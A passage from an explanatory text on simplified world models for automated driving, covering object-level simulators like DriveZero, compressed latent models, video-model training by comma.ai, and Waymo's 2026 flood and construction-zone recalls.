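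5. Give the same planner the true dynamics. If it still fails, improving the model will not be enough. With an exact simulator, Pandya's planner covered 90 per cent of the target when it began each search from the imitation policy, but only 49 per cent when it began from its previous plan. Replacing one part at a time, such as the proposals or the scores, helps to locate the fault. This check also needs a simulator, and a small gap does not prove that the model is accurate. Errors can cancel out or even help, as the smoothed rewards did in PanFlute.

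6. Measure the return in the real task, and compare it with an agent that has no model. Pandya's best planner with a learned model covered 78.4 per cent of the target, which sounds like a success until one sees that a policy trained only to imitate the demonstrations covered 78.3 per cent. The designer should also record the return that the model predicted, since the difference is the exploitability gap. Real return is the only check that includes every part of the system, but it does not identify the part that failed, and it applies to one task and one planner. It is also slow to reveal rare failures. The car that plans with merged wet and dry roads runs the light once in 125 wet approaches, so it has a 45 per cent chance of completing 100 of them without a violation.

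## Simplified models in automated driving

The crossing example has only six variables, so we could calculate how much performance we lose by dropping one. Developers of real driving software have to simplify whole streets, usually without knowing the loss in advance. Most represent the street as a list of objects and lanes, a learned latent state, or generated video of what the car's cameras would record.

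### Worlds made of objects

The coarsest models are simulators that describe each vehicle and pedestrian by position, heading and speed, and the road by lanes and traffic lights. They run very fast because they don't render images. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) explains that photorealistic simulators such as CARLA are too slow for large-scale reinforcement learning. It also cites GigaFlow, an object-level system whose policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, although the simulation includes only the hazards that the simulator can represent.

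Developers often build these worlds from logs, which are recordings of real drives. A log shows where the traffic started and how it moved afterwards. The easiest way to continue the scene is to replay everyone else's movements exactly while the simulated car is controlled separately. This assumes that the car's actions affect only its own motion. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) made this assumption deliberately. It lets an algorithm compute values by working backwards through each recording with the Bellman equation.

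Replay fails when the simulated car does something the human driver did not. Suppose the human drove through a green light at 50 km/h with another car 15 metres behind, and the simulated car brakes for a pedestrian instead. The replayed car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the simulated car about two and a half seconds later. A policy trained in this simulation would learn that braking causes collisions.

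Many simulators make the other cars react to traffic, usually with the intelligent driver model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap to the car in front and the difference in their speeds. An IDM car brakes when the car ahead brakes, but it never changes lanes to avoid a collision or gives way to another car.

### DriveZero

*DriveZero* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, trained a driving policy called DriveRL in simulated worlds that start from 922,703 recorded scenes in nuPlan, a public collection of human drives. The other vehicles replay the log in half of the worlds and follow an approximation of IDM in the other half. Some cars ahead brake suddenly to a stop, which rarely happens in the logs. A recorded car that enters the scene late appears only if the simulated car is within 5 metres and 20 degrees of the human driver's position and heading,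 because otherwise the two cars might overlap.

At each step, DriveRL receives

- up to 96 road users, including itself, at five moments 0.2 seconds apart;
- up to 256 pieces of the road map, with speed limits and the colours of traffic lights;
- its own current motion and two points it should drive towards.

The list contains fewer than 10,000 numbers, compared with about 5.9 million in one set of images from four cameras. It includes the light and the pedestrian from the crossing example and leaves out the shopfronts, but it also leaves out whether the road is wet.

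Xiaomi trained the policy with the model-free algorithm PPO in 196,608 simulated worlds at once, with no human actions to imitate. Training covered about 52 billion steps, or 330 years of driving, in 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. Because all the experience came from a simulator, the agent as a whole plans in the background, as Dyna does.

DriveRL can also search at decision time. It samples up to 63 alternatives to its preferred action and simulates each for five steps, assuming that all other road users keep turning and accelerating as they are now. It then adds a learned estimate of the final state's value. To limit model exploitation, it takes an alternative only if its score beats the preferred action's by a fixed margin. The nuPlan score combines safety, progress, comfort and some traffic rules. Search raised the average score from 93.01 to 93.57 out of 100 across three sets of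 15-second scenes, each run with replayed and with reacting traffic. The table compares DriveRL with the recorded human drives, averaged over the three sets.

| Other traffic | Human drives | DriveRL with search |
|---|---|---|
| Replays the log | 91.2 | 94.2 |
| Reacts by the IDM rule | 75.0 | 92.9 |
| Both | 83.1 | 93.57 |

The 18-point lead in reacting traffic is weak evidence about human drivers, because a recorded drive is a fixed path and can't respond when the other cars depart from the recording. The comparison in replayed traffic is fairer, but the 3-point lead there still depends on what the score includes.

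The nuPlan score does not count running red lights, and neither did DriveRL's reward. When Xiaomi added a penalty for it in a separate set of training runs, the rate of red-light violations fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent in scenes where the human driver had obeyed the light. All six nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, so choosing between the two policies by score would favour the one that runs more red lights.

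Small differences between the leading systems also mean little. *TerraZero* (2026) also reports beating the specialised planners on one of these tests, with a policy trained only by self-play, in which copies of the policy drive the other cars. *TerraZero* lists an earlier system, CaRL, at 90.60 on that test, while *DriveZero* lists it at 93.12. This difference is larger than the gap between the best systems.

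Xiaomi found that self-play made almost no difference on nuPlan (93.11 against 93.01 without search). The team thinks this is because the reacting cars in the test follow IDM, so handling more natural behaviour doesn't raise a policy's score. It still uses self-play for the version that drives on real roads.

*TerraTransfer* (2026) takes only the map from nuPlan and has the simulator place the cars and choose their destinations, so the traffic isn't tied to the recordings. Pedestrians are a weakness of both TerraTransfer and DriveRL, since neither trains them to respond to the car. DriveRL's pedestrians replay the log, so at a crossing they cross or wait whether or not the car slows down. The policy can't learn from them that slowing early encourages people to cross.

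### Adding cameras

A real car has to produce any object list it uses from sensor data. On a small fleet, Xiaomi uses separate detection and mapping software to produce the list, and DriveRL then drives the car. The team demonstrated this on a crowded city road but gives no figures for how often a person had to intervene.

Its other solution, the DriveZero planner, works directly from four camera images. Its vision network learned to reproduce the features of four general-purpose vision models with different strengths, such as finding outlines or judging depth. For each recorded moment, DriveRL computes a four-second trajectory from the object list, and the DriveZero planner learns to propose that trajectory from the images.

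On NAVSIM v1, which scores four-second trajectories against recorded scenes, the camera planner scored 94.8, the same as the human drivers. Adding 237,000 simulated scenes to its training raised this to 95.3. In a smaller version, training on DriveRL's trajectories gave a slightly lower score than training on human ones (93.61 against 93.92). Including DriveRL's trajectories for a different destination raised the score to 94.41. Human recordings can't provide these because they contain only one action per situation.

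Cameras provide information that the object list leaves out. In two example scenes, the vision network separated unusual obstacles from the road surface more clearly than one of the models it had learned from. But the planner learns to copy trajectories from DriveRL, which never received that information. If the object list doesn't distinguish a flooded road from a dry one, DriveRL drives through the water, and the camera planner learns to do the same even when its cameras show the flood. Its training would need another signal, such as a penalty for entering water, to make it use what the cameras show.

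### Learned latent states

A latent model doesn't need a designer to list which features of the scene matter. In *AD-E2E-JEPA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an image such a model can discard and still be useful for driving. They started from a frozen vision network, DINOv3, which describes each patch of the front camera's image with 1,024 numbers. The earlier models DINO-WM and JEPA-WM predict every patch, while LeWorldModel predicts a single vector for the whole image.

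Zhu and colleagues add a small network, the projector, that merges patches to reduce their number by a factor of 16 and shortens each vector to 256 numbers, leaving one number in 64. They train the projector and the dynamics model together, using the SIGReg penalty from LeWorldModel to prevent collapse.

To test the model without training a driving policy, they give it the real camera image from four seconds later as a goal. The planner then takes these steps:

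1. It takes 256 typical trajectories from a fixed collection of 8,192.
2. It simulates each one in the latent space, in eight steps of half a second.
3. It picks the trajectory whose predicted latent state is closest to that of the goal image.

The table shows NAVSIM v2 scores on 100 scenes for models that trained on the same ten hours of driving. NAVSIM v2 is a later version of the test above.

| Model | Seconds per scene | Average distance from the true end point | Score with safety terms | Score without |
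|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.7 | 12.4 m | 48.3 | 73.9 |
| DINO-WM | 91.8 | 3.9 m | 68.3 | 91.4 |
| JEPA-WM | 101.0 | 4.0 m | 74.2 | 90.9 |
| AD-E2E-JEPA | 0.8 | 4.2 m | 76.6 | 92.4 |

The compressed model drives about as well as the two that keep every patch and is over 100 times faster. With so few scenes, differences of a few points could be due to chance. On all 12,146 test scenes, a version trained on 70 hours of driving and longer rollouts scored 67.3 with the safety terms and 84.1 without them. When it could choose from all 8,192 trajectories, it scored 72.9 and 86.5.

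The gap between the two scores comes from the way NAVSIM v2 combines its measures:

score = collisions × drivable area × direction × traffic lights × driving quality

The first four terms measure safety, and driving quality is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, lane keeping and comfort. A trajectory that scores zero on any safety term scores zero overall. Among the safety terms, the model scored lowest on staying on the drivable area, with 82.0 using 256 trajectories and 86.0 using 8,192.

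One would expect this from a planner that only looks for the nearest latent state. A trajectory that ends just over the kerb may lead to nearly the same view as one that ends just inside it, and the distance between the two vectors gives the kerb no special weight. Zhu and colleagues point out that their planning does not explicitly optimise for safety.

A car could not use this planner as it stands either, because the planner needs a photograph of where the car will be in four seconds, which a car would not have. The planner is also still slow. A car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres in 0.8 seconds, and about 250 metres in the 18.2 seconds that the planner needs for all 8,192 trajectories.

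*ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) shows how a latent model can help without a goal image. An existing planner, iPad, proposes 32 trajectories. The latent model predicts the future for each trajectory as only eight vectors of 256 numbers, and these predictions are used to adjust the planner's scores. ActWorld-JEPA scored 94.1 on NAVSIM v1, compared with 91.7 for iPad, although other changes may account for part of the gain.

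### Generated video

Video models predict what the cameras will record. GAIA-1, which the British company Wayve introduced in 2023, generates driving video from earlier video, text and the car's actions. Waymo's model generates lidar readings as well as camera images. Developers use such models mainly to create situations that are rare or dangerous on real roads and to test how their software responds. *World Model for Robot Learning* describes two other uses. Drive-WM generates several possible futures and chooses the trajectory whose images look safest. DriveVLA-W0 trains a driving policy to predict future images because these provide a much richer training signal than the driver's actions alone.

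A policy can also train entirely inside the video. Goff, Hogan and colleagues at comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot, did this in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025). They wanted to fix a weakness of learning from recordings, which don't show how to recover when small steering errors take the car to positions where the human driver never was.

Goff and colleagues compared two simulators. The first estimates the depth of each point in a recorded image and redraws the scene from a slightly different position. Nothing in the scene reacts to the car, and the image becomes unreliable more than about four metres from the recorded position. Because the flaws in the image grow with distance from the recorded path, a policy can learn to steer by them instead of by the lane. To prevent this, they limited the policy's vision network to passing on about 700 bits of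 information.

The second simulator is a video model with 500 million parameters, trained on 400,000 one-minute clips. Given the last two seconds of video and the car's next position, it generates the next frame from noise in 15 steps. To limit compounding error, the team added noise to the earlier frames in 30 per cent of the training examples, so the model learned to continue from imperfect images.

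The model also receives one second of real video from later in the same recording, and must generate a scene that leads there. When the policy strays, the model can show a plausible way back to where the human driver was, and the policy learns to steer along it. The table compares the resulting policies with one that learned only from recordings. The driving tests used MetaDrive, a separate simulator. The last row gives each policy's average difference from the human trajectory on recorded drives.

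| Test | Recordings only | Redrawn images | Video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to a normal lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Error on recorded drives | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy with the lowest error on recorded drives drove by far the worst. This is another example of objective mismatch, here in a policy rather than a model.

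One drawback of showing the model future footage is that it can change the scene to match. In one example, it turned a traffic light green. This is harmless when a policy is learning to steer. But a policy learning when to brake at the crossing might learn that it doesn't need to brake for red lights, because the light would turn green to match the human driver later driving on.

Goff and colleagues avoided the problem by training only the steering. When 500 openpilot users drove with the new policies for about two months, a conventional cruise control system handled the speed. Drivers kept the system switched on for 52 per cent of the distance with the policy trained using the video model and 48 per cent with the one trained using redrawn images. These figures show that people found the system useful, but they are weak evidence of how it would drive alone, because a driver was always there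 to take over.

### What the three discard, and how they fail

| | Object lists | Latent states | Generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they discard | Anything without an entry, such as water on the road | Details that the networks drop, which nobody chose or listed | Mostly fine detail and older frames |
| Cost in the systems above | 1 second of computing for about 1,400 seconds of driving | 1 second of computing for about 1,300 seconds of driving | 15 passes through a 500-million-parameter network for each frame |
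| How errors show | Road users move oddly, while missing things leave no trace | As distances between vectors, which people can't inspect directly | Partly on screen, but a false event can look real |

These figures are for one graphics processor and are only roughly comparable, because the first includes training the policy and the second covers a single camera. Still, they show that a learned model can be nearly as fast as one that represents the scene as a list of objects, if it compresses the images enough. DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, which keep every image patch, simulate only about 10 seconds of driving per second of computation.

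Errors in object lists are the easiest to correct once someone has noticed them, because a designer can add an entry for water. In a latent model, the designer first has to find out whether the vectors record the water. Zhu and colleagues tested their model by adding the human driver's trajectory to the 256 candidates. The model ranked it first in 54 per cent of scenes, but this result doesn't show what the model missed in the others.

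Many errors are visible in generated video, but some can be found only by measuring. When Goff and colleagues commanded the simulated car to shift half a metre sideways, the video showed a smaller shift.

### The Waymo recalls of 2026

Waymo has more experience with driverless operation than almost any other company, but its cars still mishandle some combinations of ordinary conditions. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car slowed down at a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit but drove into the water, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* from the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026). The Next Web (2026) places the incident in San Antonio and reports that nobody was hurt. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems, whose software might slow the car and then let it enter standing water on faster roads (NHTSA, 2026). While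 engineers worked on a fix, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps.

A second recall, in June, covered 3,871 vehicles that might "enter a closed freeway construction zone" and keep driving at speed (NHTSA, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) lists one such entry in the Phoenix area on April 11, five on April 19, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, when cars drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo began updating the software on June 16 and returned to freeways on June 25, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the regulator's record.

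The problem came back, and in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had not stayed stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Days earlier, California had barred the company from the state's freeways, partly because three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury connected with the closed lanes, and that it was still developing a remedy.

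Rain, fast roads, cones and freeways are each familiar, but the failures came from combinations of conditions, such as deep water on a fast road, or a lane closure on a freeway where the car was also monitoring other hazards. Each added condition multiplies the number of possible combinations, as with the states of the crossing.

The recalls do not show which part of the software failed. The regulator, as quoted by the Washington Times, attributed the June defect to giving too much priority to other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists the affected component only as the fifth-generation driving system, which is the entire system. A fault in the map, a prediction or a handwritten rule could lead to the same behaviour.

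They don't show whether a world model was involved either. A company can use a world model to train or test its software without running the model in the car, and a model that never generated a flood might contribute to a failure without being part of the defective software. A recall also doesn't mean that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, who drive into floods too. Waymo's reported rate of injury crashes is well below that of human drivers.

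### More simulation, or more lessons from failures?

The best reason to use simulation is that real failures are too rare and too risky to learn from alone. An engineer can simulate one closed lane with a thousand combinations of speed, lighting and cone spacing.

Simulation is also the only quick way to test a fix. The freeway entries that led to the June recall happened on three days out of 38. If an update changed nothing and such days kept occurring at that rate, Waymo would have about a 5 per cent chance of driving for 37 days without another. It would need more than five weeks on the freeway to be reasonably sure from road data alone that the update had helped, and any repeat in that time could hurt someone.

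Real failures can reveal what a simulator leaves out, as when a single car in San Antonio showed that floodwater mattered. If a simulator represents the world as a set of objects that does not include water, a policy could drive in it for 330 years without meeting a flood. A video model can generate a flood, but it may wrongly predict what happens when a car enters deep water if its training videos rarely showed this. More computing time would not correct either model.

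But failures make a poor data set. The thirteen entries before the June recall fell on only three days and probably involved a few closures, so they provide much less information than thirteen independent records would. Fixing only those cases may also leave similar ones unfixed. The November recall is consistent with this, although Waymo has not said whether the later entries had the same cause.

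The two approaches work best together. A failure can supply the starting scene, and the simulator can vary everything around it, much as Xiaomi added sudden braking to recorded traffic. This requires a model that can represent what went wrong. For a lane closure, a list of objects may be enough if it includes the cones and the simulated drivers react to them. For a flood, the designers would have to add the water's depth to the list and model its effect on the car, which they can measure safely on a test track.
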